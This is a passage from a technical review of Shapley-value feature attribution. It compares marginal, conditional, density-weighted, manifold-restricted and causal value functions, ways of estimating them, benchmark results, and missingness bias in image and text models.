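The auditor can't tell from the conditional attribution why race is informative. The model might rely on neighbourhood, on income or on both, and the attribution to race would combine them. The attribution also doesn't show that the model uses race, so an auditor who needs to establish that has to check separately. Kumar and colleagues endorse neither value function, because they think each creates serious problems.

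Researchers who develop conditional methods, by contrast, often take Lundberg and Lee's definition as the target and regard the marginal value as a poor approximation to it. In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) describe results that ignore correlations as biased and potentially incorrect. Aas and Jullum, who co-wrote the study, had earlier developed several of the methods it compares. They defend the definition by arguing that a conditional average summarises the whole distribution of possible outputs and is the best prediction under squared error.

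Those are good reasons to use the conditional average to predict the model's output from partial information, but they don't address Janzing and colleagues' first premise. Whether the marginal value is "biased" depends on which quantity one wants to estimate.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) give another argument for the conditional value in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. Two models that return the same output for every case that can occur have the same conditional attributions, even if their formulas differ. Frye and colleagues think an explanation should depend on those outputs and not on which of two matching fields appears in the formula. An engineer who needs to know which field to fix would disagree, because that depends on which one the model reads.

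### When the model predicts as well as possible

Frye and colleagues also show that conditional attributions have a simple meaning for an ideal model. Suppose f(x) is the true probability of an outcome y given all the features, p(y | x). The conditional value averages this probability over the absent features A, using their distribution among cases that share the present values:

v(S) = the average of p(y | x_S, X_A), given X_S = x_S = p(y | x_S).

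The second step applies the ordinary rule for averaging probabilities. If a lender's model gave each applicant's true probability of repaying, v({years}) would be the share of applicants with her length of service who repay. Each feature would then receive credit for how much it changes the best available prediction of the outcome, and the calculation would no longer depend on the model.

This argument is strong for a researcher who wants to learn about the data, but less helpful to someone who suspects the model is wrong, because the result applies only as the model approaches the true probabilities. If the model is imperfect, v(S) also includes the model's errors in the average.

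Frye and colleagues checked the result on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they had taken ecstasy or mushrooms. The forest was correct for 82.2% of people in the test set, 57% of whom were in the larger class. With so few possible answers, they could estimate the conditional value by finding people who matched on the present features. They averaged the attributions over many people to measure how much each feature contributed to the forest's accuracy.

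For comparison, Frye and colleagues trained a new forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and used its accuracy as the value of that subset. The resulting Shapley values agreed with the conditional attributions of the original forest. They show the agreement in a chart but don't report a numerical measure of it.

The check supports the claim that conditional attributions can identify the features that best predict an outcome without retraining the model a thousand times. It compares averages over the population, so it doesn't show that individual explanations would also agree. It also doesn't settle the dispute with Janzing and colleagues, because retraining a forest measures how much information each feature carries about LSD use, not which features the original forest relied on.

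### Estimating the averages

Most data sets have too many features, or too many possible values, for exact matching. Olsen and colleagues compare two general strategies. One is to draw realistic values for the absent features, run the model on each draw and average the outputs. The other is to fit a regression that predicts f(X) from the present features alone. This regression estimates v(S) because the conditional average is the prediction with the smallest mean squared error.

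The simplest way to draw realistic values is to assume that the features are jointly normal. A program estimates their means μ and covariances Σ from the training data. Given the present features, the absent ones are then also normal, with

mean = μ_A + Σ_AS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

covariance = Σ_AA − Σ_AS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SA.

The subscripts mark the parts of μ and Σ that belong to the absent features A and the present features S. When only years in job is present in the credit example, income has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75. The program draws incomes from this distribution and averages the scores, which gives a value close to 1.

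Incomes in real data are usually skewed. A Gaussian copula allows for this by assuming normality only in how the features vary together. It converts each value to the normal score with the same rank, draws the absent scores with the formulas above, and converts them back to the original scale.

Kernel weighting measures how far each training case is from the explained input on the present features and gives closer cases more weight, so it doesn't need to assume a distribution. The absent values come from the closest cases, typically enough of them to make up 95% of the total weight. If the weights fall off quickly with distance, very few cases count and the estimate is noisy. If they barely fall off, all cases count almost equally and the result is close to the marginal value. The method works poorly when many features are present, because hardly any case is close on all of them.

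Generative models learn the distribution from the data. One version fits a decision tree for each coalition. The tree groups training cases with similar present features, and the absent values are drawn from the group that contains the explained input. Another version trains a single neural network, a variational autoencoder, to fill in randomly hidden features, so that it can draw absent values for any coalition. Both can handle categories such as occupation, which the normal, copula and kernel methods can't use without first converting them to numbers.

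The regression strategy also has two versions. An analyst can train a separate regression for each coalition, which takes 254 regressions for 8 features and 16,382 for 14. Unlike the retrained models in the drug study, these regressions predict the original model's output rather than the real outcome. Alternatively, the analyst can train one surrogate model for all coalitions. Its inputs are the feature values, with a placeholder for each absent one, and often a marker for each feature showing whether it is absent. Listing every coalition for 1,000 training cases produces 254,000 rows with 8 features and about 65.5 million with 16. With a neural network, the analyst can avoid listing them all by sampling coalitions at random during training.

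Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid the training step by using TabPFN, a neural network that its developers had already trained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. TabPFN takes a table of examples as part of its input and makes predictions for new rows. For each coalition, Olsen and Christensen give it the columns for the present features and the original model's outputs, and it returns an estimate of v(S).

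They also gave TabPFN the full table and marked the absent features of the explained input as missing, which TabPFN allows. This worked badly, and they suspect the reason is that TabPFN's training data contained few examples with whole columns missing. A model that accepts missing values therefore doesn't necessarily give good conditional averages.

### Accuracy and cost

Olsen and colleagues first tested the methods on simulated data with known conditional attributions. They used eight normally distributed features, 1,000 training cases and several levels of correlation. The methods that assumed a normal or nearly normal distribution were usually the most accurate. On data from a skewed distribution with heavier tails, the method that assumed a normal distribution got worse and the variational autoencoder did very well. Sampling absent features independently of the present ones worked well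 only when correlations were very low.

That last result is the opposite of what Janzing and colleagues found because Olsen and colleagues use conditional rather than marginal attributions as their benchmark. Neither result can show which definition is better.

The true conditional values of real data are unknown, so Olsen and colleagues use a score that Frye and colleagues proposed. The score is the squared difference between f(x) and the estimated v(S), averaged over coalitions and test cases. Even a perfect estimate would not score zero, because the features in S don't fully determine the output. Apart from sampling error, the score equals the estimate's true squared error plus a constant that is the same for every method. It can therefore rank the methods but can't show how close the best one is to the true values.

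The table combines results from both studies. Lower scores are better, and a dash means that there is no result.

| Method | Abalone (7 features) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Census income (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Kernel weighting | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Normal distribution | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
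| Variational autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate boosted trees | 1.190 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Neural surrogate | 1.169 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| TabPFN, separate coalitions | 1.136 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

The choice matters most for the abalone data, which contain shellfish measurements with an average correlation of 0.89. Every method that models the correlations scores far better on these data than marginal draws do. In the census data, the numerical features are almost uncorrelated and the differences are much smaller.

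No method is best on all four data sets. Olsen and colleagues recommend choosing a regression similar to the model it has to explain. The wine results support this, since the wine model is a random forest and separate random forests explain it best. TabPFN scores 0.129, and some other versions of it score as high as 0.145, which is no better than ignoring the correlations. Olsen and Christensen say that where TabPFN isn't the best method, it is only marginally worse, but this understates the gap on the wine data. Even if the separate forests had no error at all, TabPFN's squared error would be 0.058.

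The neural surrogate also scored slightly worse than marginal draws on the census data, after about three and a half days of computing time. Frye and colleagues got better results on a version of the same data, where their surrogate scored 0.025 and marginal draws scored 0.034. Whether a surrogate improves on marginal draws can depend on how a team builds and trains it.

The best possible score is rarely known, but Frye and colleagues could match people exactly in the drug data and found it to be 0.0436. Their surrogate came very close, with 0.0441, while their generative model scored 0.0536 and marginal draws 0.0634. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative model. But the surrogate works for only one model, while a generative model can help explain any model that uses the same data.

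Computing time varies greatly between methods. In one of the simulations, the normal method took about 37 minutes to explain 250 predictions. A set of flexible regressions took under two minutes to train and then explained all 250 in about half a second, while two neural surrogates took roughly 8 and 14 hours to train. On the census data, separate boosted trees needed 35 days of processor time and separate random forests needed 98. TabPFN took about 11 hours in its faster setting and about three days in its slower one, but it ran on a graphics card, so the times aren't directly comparable.

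Olsen and Christensen report that on the abalone data with all eight features, TabPFN took 4 minutes, compared with 12 hours for the previous best method, and scored 3.3% better. The gain in speed is less impressive because a simpler alternative, separate regressions of the same type as the explained model, took under 4 minutes on an ordinary processor and scored almost the same as the 12-hour method.

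Most of these studies report a single estimate with no margin of error, but Gnasso gives confidence intervals for a feature's overall importance, using a copula to model the correlations. In simulations with five independent normal features and 500 cases, his 95% intervals contained the true importance between 91% and 96% of the time. Because the features were independent, this test doesn't show how well the method handles correlation. If the chosen type of copula can't describe the real data, the interval centres on the wrong value. Gnasso proves an upper limit on that error, but calculating it requires knowing how far the chosen copula is from the true one.

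More realistic averages may not help the people who read the explanations. In the user study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, conditional attributions significantly increased participants' confidence but did not make their decisions more accurate.

### Why Tree SHAP's branch weights are not conditional averages

Researchers often describe Tree SHAP's branch-weighting option, which needs no background data, as conditional. At each split, the method follows the branch the explained input would take, unless the split feature is absent, in which case it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the number of training cases in each. This is fast because the tree already stores these counts.

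If a tree uses only income, years in job never affects the path. When only years in job is present, the method weights the income branches by their shares among all applicants, so v({years}) equals v(∅) and years in job receives zero. The conditional value would give it credit. Kumar and colleagues list the method as conditional, but they also point out that the trees contain no information about unused features.

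The results can also depend on the order in which a tree uses its features. Suppose a lender approves only applicants with both long service and high income. Half of applicants have long service, half have high income, and 80% of those with one also have the other. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. For an applicant with both features, symmetry means that both the marginal and conditional SHAP values are 0.3 for each feature.

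Suppose the tree checks income first and then checks service for applicants with high incomes. If only income is present, the method follows the high-income branch and uses the 80% of applicants there who have long service, so v({income}) = 0.8. This matches the conditional value. If only service is present, the method gives each branch of the income check a weight of one half, so v({service}) = 0.5. This ignores what long service indicates about income and matches the marginal value. With v(∅) = 0.4, income receives 0.45 and service 0.15. If the tree checked service first, the two attributions would swap, although every applicant would get the same decision.

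Frye and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the drug study. Tree SHAP's results roughly followed the marginal attributions, but gave more credit to the most predictive feature and somewhat less to the others. They explain that trees tend to use the most predictive features first, and that Tree SHAP favours those features. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi in an email that the method assumes "the distribution generated by the tree". That distribution may differ from the data's, so researchers who want conditional attributions need another method.

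### Splitting an attribution in two

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* proposes reporting two parts of each conditional attribution. When feature i joins a coalition S, some other features T are still absent. The method adds an intermediate step in which feature i takes its value from the explained input but T keeps the distribution it had before:

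model part = E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_T) | x_S] − E[f(X) | x_S]

dependence part = E[f(X) | x_S, xᵢ] − E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_T) | x_S].

The parts add up to feature i's conditional contribution, and averaging each part over all feature orders splits the feature's attribution in the same way. Heskes and colleagues had made a similar split using causal effects, but this version needs only the correlations in the data.

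In the credit example, filling in the applicant's years in job while leaving income at its usual distribution doesn't change the average score. Learning her years in job then raises her expected income from 0 to 0.5 and her expected score from 0 to 1. If her income is already known, neither step changes the score. Averaging the two cases gives years in job a model part of 0 and a dependence part of 0.5.

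| Feature | Marginal attribution | Conditional attribution | Model part | Dependence part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Income | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The model part always has the dummy property, but it isn't the same as the marginal attribution. Income's model part is 1.5 because, when years in job comes first, the method compares her income with the 0.5 expected for someone with her years in the job instead of the overall average of 0. The model parts also don't add up to the difference between her score and the average, so a user who wants the marginal attributions has to calculate them separately.

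The paper tests this distinction on a linear model of Boston house prices. It selects the features with the most negative attributions, replaces them with average values and measures how much the predicted price rises. Marginal attributions work best when the replacements are overall averages, and the model parts when they are averages for similar towns. Both results follow from the formulas for a linear model, so the test mainly confirms the calculation.

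The split is more informative when the two parts move in opposite directions, because a single conditional attribution would combine them. In a model that predicts forest fires in Algeria, the model part for rain falls as rainfall increases (rank correlation −0.88), while the dependence part rises (correlation 0.75). The paper links this rise to rain's association with temperature and wind speed in the data.

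The method is meant to serve two kinds of reader with one explanation. A convict could see that race had no direct effect on a predicted risk of reoffending, while a patient could see that obesity was associated with a high heart rate and therefore with a higher predicted risk of a heart attack. The paper suggests that the patient could lower the risk by losing weight. That follows only if obesity causes the high heart rate, but the dependence part of the explanation would be the same if a third factor caused both.

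The split is also harder to calculate than ordinary conditional attributions. Both need the same model of the correlations, but the split can't use Kernel SHAP's efficient regression for the model part and has to sample feature orders instead. The paper acknowledges that the distinction may not mean much to readers outside machine learning and leaves testing with experts in other fields to future work.

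## Evaluating the model on inputs that could not occur

Computing either the single-reference or the marginal value means running the model on splices, which combine the explained input's values for the present features with another case's values for the absent ones. The combination may not be real even if both cases are.

Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third of which is always the product of the other two, so nearly every splice is impossible. Suppose the explained input is (1, 2, 2) and a background case is (−1, 0.5, −0.5). When only the first two features are present, the spliced input is (1, 2, −0.5), which cannot occur because the third value would have to be 2. Neither the training data nor any later case contains an input like this.

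Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training cases, so it does little to control the output for inputs far from all of them. A linear model continues along its fitted line, while a neural network can return almost anything. Kumar and colleagues object that these outputs affect the attributions for a realistic case even though they may have nothing to do with it.

Splices can still be realistic when features are correlated. In the credit example, applicants with long service and a fairly low income are less common than those with long service and a high income, but they exist. Unrealistic splices become more common as the features become more closely linked.

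### Two models that agree on every real case

The data manifold is the region of input space where real cases lie. Frye and colleagues explain that if n features reflect only d hidden factors, plus a little noise, real cases lie close to a d-dimensional surface defined by n − d equations. In the example from Kumar and colleagues, the surface has two dimensions and the equation is x₃ − x₁x₂ = 0.

Most real data do not obey exact equations, so *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, by Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, defines the manifold by density instead. The manifold includes every input x whose density p(x) is above a threshold ε. Users can also set the threshold so that the manifold contains a chosen share of cases, such as 95%.

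When an equation holds for every real case, adding a multiple of it to a model changes the formula but no real prediction. Suppose the lender's file records income in two fields, a and b, which always agree. Compare these two models:

f = 2a

g = 2a + 10(a − b)

They give every real applicant the same score. For an applicant with a = b = 1, when both fields average 0, the attributions are as follows.

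| Model | Marginal, field a | Marginal, field b | Conditional, field a | Conditional, field b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| g | 12 | −10 | 1 | 1 |

The marginal attributions differ because they combine the applicant's value in one field with someone else's value in the other, while the conditional attributions are the same because they use only real applicants. Researchers have shown that developers could make a biased model look fair by exploiting this kind of freedom in how it handles unrealistic inputs.

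### Outliers, census records and shellfish

Frye and colleagues measured how often splicing leads to a wrong explanation by creating data for which they knew the right one. Each of their 10,000 cases had 20 features and a hidden value of 0 or 1. In 99% of cases, every feature was a noisy reading of the hidden value. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a common type of outlier detector, classified every case correctly. Since only the first five features made a case an outlier, Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five had the largest attributions.

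Marginal attributions were wrong for about a quarter of outliers with very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional attributions were wrong far less often.

The errors arise because splicing creates new outliers. If most of the explained case's features are near 0 and the background case's features are near 1, mixing them breaks the usual agreement between features. The detector can then flag an outlier even when none of the five anomalous features is present. This output is arguably correct, since such a mixture would be an anomaly in real data. The mistake is to use it as the prediction for a case whose other features are unknown. Frye and colleagues instead attribute the errors to uncontrolled behaviour off the manifold.

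In another study, Frye and colleagues used records of 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a neural network to predict who earned more than $50,000, then produced a second version whose output depended much less on the sex field. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people and were equally accurate. However, the average marginal attribution for sex was zero in the second version, while the conditional attributions were similar for both.

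Frye and colleagues consider the zero misleading, because two models that behave almost identically on real people must have almost the same bias. But the zero is a reasonable description of how the second version uses the sex field. The study is also imperfect evidence about impossible inputs, because changing the sex field and leaving age and education alone usually produces a person who could exist. The two versions may therefore also differ on realistic inputs.

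In the third study, a network used eight physical measurements of abalone, a type of shellfish, to predict whether each animal was older than the median age. Frye and colleagues averaged the attributions for the correct answer over many animals to show how much each measurement contributed to the network's accuracy. One measurement had a large negative average with the marginal value, as if the network would do better without it, but all the averages were positive with the conditional value.

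A simpler example from the same paper helps explain the negative result. A model predicts deaths from the severity of a disease and the intensity of treatment. Severely ill patients usually receive intensive treatment, which slightly lowers their risk. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose half of patients are severely ill, and 80% of them receive intensive treatment, compared with 20% of the others. The true risk of death, which the model predicts perfectly, is

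0.2 + 0.6 × severity − 0.1 × treatment,

where severity and treatment are each 0 or 1. Treatment's average attribution is then about −0.01 with the marginal value and +0.02 with the conditional value. The marginal figure is negative because intensive treatment lowers the predicted risk, but the patients who receive it are more likely to die.

All four combinations of severity and treatment occur in this example, so erratic outputs can't be the cause. The marginal value leaves out the information that treatment also gives about how ill a patient is. So it is a poor way to divide up a model's accuracy when features are correlated, even if every spliced input is realistic.

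### What spliced inputs can reveal

Defenders of the marginal value can reply that spliced inputs show how the function behaves. A program returns an output for any valid input, and engineers often try unusual inputs to find faults. In the example with two income fields, a clerk's typing error that raises field b by 0.1 would lower g's score by 1, a weakness that f doesn't have. The marginal attributions of 12 and −10 for g reveal this sensitivity, while the conditional attributions are the same for both models.

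A model's behavior on feature combinations missing from its training data matters when it may receive such combinations in use, whether because of typing errors, broken sensors, false entries or a change in the population. It also matters to an engineer who has to repair the model, or to an auditor who needs to know whether the model uses a prohibited field. It matters much less to an applicant whose details are correct and who wants to understand her own score.

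Frye and colleagues respond that splicing is not a controlled study of how a model depends on its features. A marginal attribution averages over many strange inputs, and in a complex model that average may not describe how the model responds to any particular fault. An engineer worried about typing errors would learn more by testing the model on inputs that contain them.

Unrealistic inputs can also make attributions less informative. On handwritten digits, Frye and colleagues found that marginal attributions gave pixels credit mainly when most of the other pixels were already present. With fewer pixels present, the spliced images were too unlike real digits for the network to make sensible predictions. Conditional attributions showed the pen strokes more clearly.

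People can find less realistic comparisons easier to understand, though a clear explanation can still be misleading. Analysts in the user study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues rated as clearest a version that draws each absent feature separately, which produces even less realistic inputs than the marginal value does.

### Weighting the output by data density

One remedy keeps the spliced inputs but reduces the influence of unlikely ones. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, propose the value function

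v(S) = f(x_S, r_A) × p(x_S, r_A),

where p is the density of the data at the spliced input. If a combination never occurs, p is zero and the model's output for it has no effect. A second version averages over many references.

Yeh and colleagues show that this is the only value function that meets a list of conditions, including linearity, symmetry and a dummy property, all applied to the model and the data density together. Another condition is robustness, which requires that if two models differ by at most δ/p(x) at every input x, their values of v(S) differ by at most Tδ, where T is a fixed number. The models may therefore differ greatly on rare inputs but only slightly on common ones.

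Conditional values fail this robustness condition too. If the present features have a rare combination of values, the conditional average depends entirely on the model's outputs for rare cases. Yeh and colleagues tested this with two census models that agreed on more than 99% of test cases. Single-reference and marginal values both gave sex a positive average attribution for one model and a negative one for the other. The average attribution differed by more than half with conditional values, but only slightly with density weighting.

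However, the condition is so strict that any value function that explains f itself can fail it. With all features present, v must equal f(x), but the condition allows two models to differ by any amount at x if x is rare enough. Density weighting passes because it explains the product of the model's output and the data density, so its attributions add up to f(x)p(x) − f(r)p(r), not f(x) − f(r).

Density weighting can produce nonzero attributions even when a model ignores its inputs. Suppose a lender gives every applicant a score of 1. With the average applicant as the reference, an applicant with years = 1 and income = 1 gets an attribution of about −0.045 for each feature. The attributions are negative because she is less typical than the average applicant, even though their scores are the same.

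Taufiq and colleagues give an example in which all the credit goes to the wrong feature. Two independent features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is f = exp(x₁²/2), which uses only x₁. The density is

p(x) = (1/2π) × exp(−x₁²/2) × exp(−x₂²/2).

Multiplying f by p cancels the terms in x₁ and leaves (1/2π) × exp(−x₂²/2), so x₁ receives zero attribution for every input. For the input (1, 1) with reference (0, 0), the single-reference method attributes 0.65 to x₁ and zero to x₂, while density weighting attributes zero to x₁ and −0.06 to x₂. The model is unusual because its average over the population is infinite and its marginal attributions are undefined. But the single-reference comparison still shows that density weighting can give zero attribution to the only feature a model uses.

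Results on photographs fit this objection. Yeh and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked pixels from 50 images and measured how quickly the output fell, where a lower score means a faster fall. When they measured f × p, density weighting scored 0.207, compared with 0.27 for the single-reference value and 0.348 for the conditional value. When they measured f alone, the single-reference value scored best at 0.504, followed by density weighting at 0.549 and the conditional value at 0.556.

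Density weighting does have the advantage of faster training. In the same experiment, training a classifier to estimate the density took 74 seconds, whereas training the surrogate for the conditional value took about 50 minutes. Calculating the attributions for one image then took half an hour with either method.

### Discarding unrealistic splices

Taufiq and colleagues propose to ignore unrealistic inputs altogether. Blöbaum and Minorics, who wrote the 2019 paper with Janzing, still argue that explaining a model requires setting features and not merely observing them. But they now restrict the resulting inputs to a region Z, which is normally an estimate of the data manifold:

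v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

This equals

E[f(X) × 1(X ∈ Z) | do(X_S = x_S)] / P(X ∈ Z | do(X_S = x_S)),

where 1(X ∈ Z) is 1 for inputs inside the region and 0 for those outside. If the model's inputs don't affect one another, the calculation starts with the same splices as the marginal value, discards those outside Z and averages the model's output over the rest. A classifier trained to distinguish real cases from artificial ones can decide which splices to keep.

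In the credit example, let Z be the densest region that contains 95% of applicants. When only years in job is present, with a value of 1, the method keeps incomes between about −1.4 and 2.4. Their average is slightly above zero, so years in job receives an attribution of 0.13. If Z contains only the densest 50% of applicants, the attribution rises to 0.45, close to the conditional value of 0.5. As Z expands to include every input, the attribution falls to the marginal value of zero.

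A larger Z therefore keeps the attributions closer to the marginal ones and gives less credit for correlation, but it includes more outputs that training did little to control. Taufiq and colleagues prove that their method stays at least as close to the distribution that the intervention would produce as any other method that averages the model's output and ignores its behaviour outside Z. They don't give a general rule for how large Z should be.

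The restriction also weakens some of the usual properties:

- Dummy property: an unused feature is only guaranteed an attribution of zero if its value has no effect on whether an input falls inside Z.
- Symmetry: two features that the model treats identically, and that have equal values in x, are only guaranteed equal attributions if Z, as well as the data density, is symmetric in them.
- Efficiency: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output within Z, not the average over the whole population.

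Linearity still holds as long as Z stays the same.

The dummy property fails in Janzing and colleagues' example, where the model returns the first of two identical binary features. Suppose Z contains just (0, 0) and (1, 1). When only the second feature is present, with value 1, the method discards (0, 1) and keeps (1, 1). v is then 1 instead of ½, and each feature receives ¼. These restricted attributions match the conditional ones that Janzing and colleagues criticised.

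Taufiq and colleagues defend this loss by noting that a model that doesn't use a feature can match, at every point in Z, another model that does. If only behaviour inside Z matters, they argue, a zero attribution could be misleading. This resembles Frye and colleagues' argument for the conditional value, and accepting it means giving up some of the ability to identify which input a program reads.

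Their main test used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that returned the first. Taufiq and colleagues then altered the model outside a region that held about 99.9% of cases, so that it also used the second feature there. Both models had a test error of zero. The researchers counted how often the second feature had the larger attribution, ignoring its sign, across 500 cases:

- For the original model, this never happened with the marginal value. It happened in 4% of cases with the restricted value, about 20% with density weighting and more than 30% with the conditional value.
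- For the altered model, the figure rose to more than 50% with the marginal value but only about 10% with the restricted value, which was the lowest of the four.

The experiments on two real data sets about crime used classifiers that relied only on race for realistic inputs. The restricted value ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an irrelevant feature first, while the other three methods ranked irrelevant features first more often than they did race.

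These results support the method as a compromise, but the tests favour it in two ways. The benchmark was the original model's marginal attribution, and the experiments by Janzing and colleagues also used a marginal benchmark. The researchers also altered the models in the same kind of region that the restricted value excludes. In practice, a user has to estimate Z without knowing where the model behaves strangely, and changes inside Z can still affect the attributions. If the real manifold is very thin, few splices will fall inside it.

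### Making gaps familiar to the model

Another approach changes the model so that it can handle missing inputs. This is especially useful for images, where filling in missing areas can produce pictures unlike any photograph. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "missingness bias" for model errors that the filler itself causes.

Researchers blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs and ran a convolutional network on them, a type of image classifier that needs a complete grid of pixels. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, apparently because of the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of each image was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with the subject. Predictions changed quickly even when the researchers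 blacked out the least relevant areas first.

Evaluating a model on inputs that could not occur can also make explanations unreliable. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, which, like SHAP, measures how the output changes when parts of an input are missing. They filled the missing parts of images with each of eight colours in turn and compared the areas that LIME ranked highest. For the convolutional network, explanations made with different colours agreed little more than random ones did.

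A vision transformer can avoid using a filler. It divides an image into patches and converts each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its layers can process any number of tokens, so a user can remove a patch by dropping its token. The user can also mask the patch by setting its attention weight to zero, which stops it from affecting the rest of the calculation. With dropped tokens, the transformer usually kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing. When the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

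Researchers disagree about whether transformers also need special training. Jain and colleagues retrained both types of network with half the patches missing. Retraining greatly reduced the convolutional network's bias but made little difference to the transformer, so they consider it unnecessary for transformers. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) found in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* that training with random masks was important for handling partial images properly. The two findings may be compatible because Jain and colleagues mostly checked whether the predicted class changed. SHAP usually explains the probability of a class, which can be wrong even when the predicted class is right.

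Deleting words from a text may not be neutral either. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) point out in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that a language model's representation of a word often depends on its position, which can change when earlier words are deleted.

### Recent tests of masking

The filler can also distort tests of explanations. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that random masks could change a classifier's prediction even when most of the image's content remained. Tests that delete pixels often could not reliably distinguish valid explanations from random ones.

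In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found a similar problem with a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They tested several methods for highlighting important areas, but not SHAP. For each method, they deleted the highest-ranked patches first and measured the model's average confidence, where lower is better. The table shows the scores for random deletion and for the best method with each type of filler.

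| How patches were deleted | Random order | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Black, far darker than any real scan | 0.355 | 0.346 |
| Darkest value in the same scan | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 |

With the extreme black filler, the best method barely beat chance. Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking, which separated the methods from random deletion much more clearly. But filling with the darkest value in each scan worked almost as well, so the extreme filler may have been the main problem. The study covered 116 test scans, and the classifier was right only 57% of the time.

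Sridhar and colleagues tried to correct missingness bias without retraining the model. They apply a linear correction, Wz + b, to the model's raw class scores, z. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the complete input as closely as possible. Because the bias depends on how much is missing, they recommend a separate correction for each level of masking.

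They tested this on eight medical data sets of images, text and tables. They measured bias by how much masking changed the proportion of cases assigned to each class. The correction often matched or outperformed retraining, although retraining had less bias on brain scans. On those scans, SHAP also did better with the corrected model at identifying features that were enough to preserve the original prediction. XGBoost, a popular type of tree model, has built-in support for missing values, but this made the bias worse on two of the tabular data sets.

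The measure has a serious limitation, because masking should sometimes change the class proportions. If 60% of patients are healthy and a model has no information about any of them, the most accurate prediction for every patient is "healthy". The proportion of healthy predictions would then rise to 100%, and the measure would count this as bias. A model could also get a perfect score by assigning classes at random in the right proportions. The tests of SHAP are therefore more useful evidence than the bias scores alone.

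### What the output on a partial input means

A network that handles missing features well still needs a target for its output on incomplete inputs. Covert and colleagues hide random patches and train a copy of the original model to match the original's predictions. Like the surrogates described earlier, the best possible copy returns the conditional value. If a classifier instead learns directly from labelled images with random patches hidden, its output approaches p(y | x_S), the probability of class y given the visible patches. Both outputs therefore use the visible features as evidence about the missing ones. *FW-Shapley* (2025) uses the same kind of value function because it captures how much a model relies on the information that features convey.

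In the credit example, a network trained this way would learn to estimate the score from years in job whenever income is hidden, so years in job would again receive an attribution of 0.5.

This is consistent with the argument of Janzing and colleagues, even though hiding income is an intervention on the network's input. "Hidden" is now a value that the network can receive, so v(S) is a single-reference value with every feature hidden in the reference. It correctly describes what the new network does when someone hides a feature. The new network uses years in job when income is hidden, so crediting years in job doesn't violate the dummy property for that network, though it would for the original model.

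Whether this is acceptable depends on which model the lender uses. If the lender trained its scoring model with masks from the start and uses it for real decisions, the attributions describe the model that makes those decisions. But they still depend on how the model responds to missing information, even though real applicants may never have any missing. If the lender trained a separate copy only to explain an older model, the attributions only estimate the older model's conditional attributions.

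Training with masks can also target the marginal value instead of the conditional value. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a model that returns a prediction together with an attribution for each feature. During training, it averages over values of the hidden features drawn without regard to the visible ones, and learns attributions that match those averages. With this target, years in job would receive zero, but training again relies on combinations of feature values that may never occur together.

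When a transformer drops patches without having been trained on partial images, its output shows how that network responds to the remaining patches. Nothing in its training guarantees that this output equals a conditional or a marginal average.

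## Using causal relations among the features

A marginal attribution describes the effect of changing a number in the model's input and leaving the rest of the record alone. *Causal Shapley Values* objects that people who ask for an explanation usually have the real features in mind, and changing one of those often changes others. If long service raises pay, an applicant's years in her job affect her score through her income, even when the model doesn't use those years as an input. Marginal attributions show only the direct effects of features, so they leave out root causes, such as genetic markers, that work mainly through other features.

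### Setting the real features

For this purpose Heskes and colleagues use the causal value,

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Janzing and colleagues apply the same expression to the model's input fields, while Heskes and colleagues apply it to the applicant's actual circumstances.

In the credit example, suppose that long service raises income and that this explains the whole correlation of 0.5. Setting everyone's years in job to 1 raises the average income to 0.5 and the average score to 1, so v({years}) = 1. The attributions are then 0.5 for years in job and 1.5 for income. If instead people stay longer in well-paid jobs, or age increases both features, setting years in job has no effect on anyone's income. Then v({years}) = 0, and the attributions are 0 for years in job and 2 for income.

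The causal value therefore lacks the dummy property, because years in job can receive credit although the model doesn't use it.

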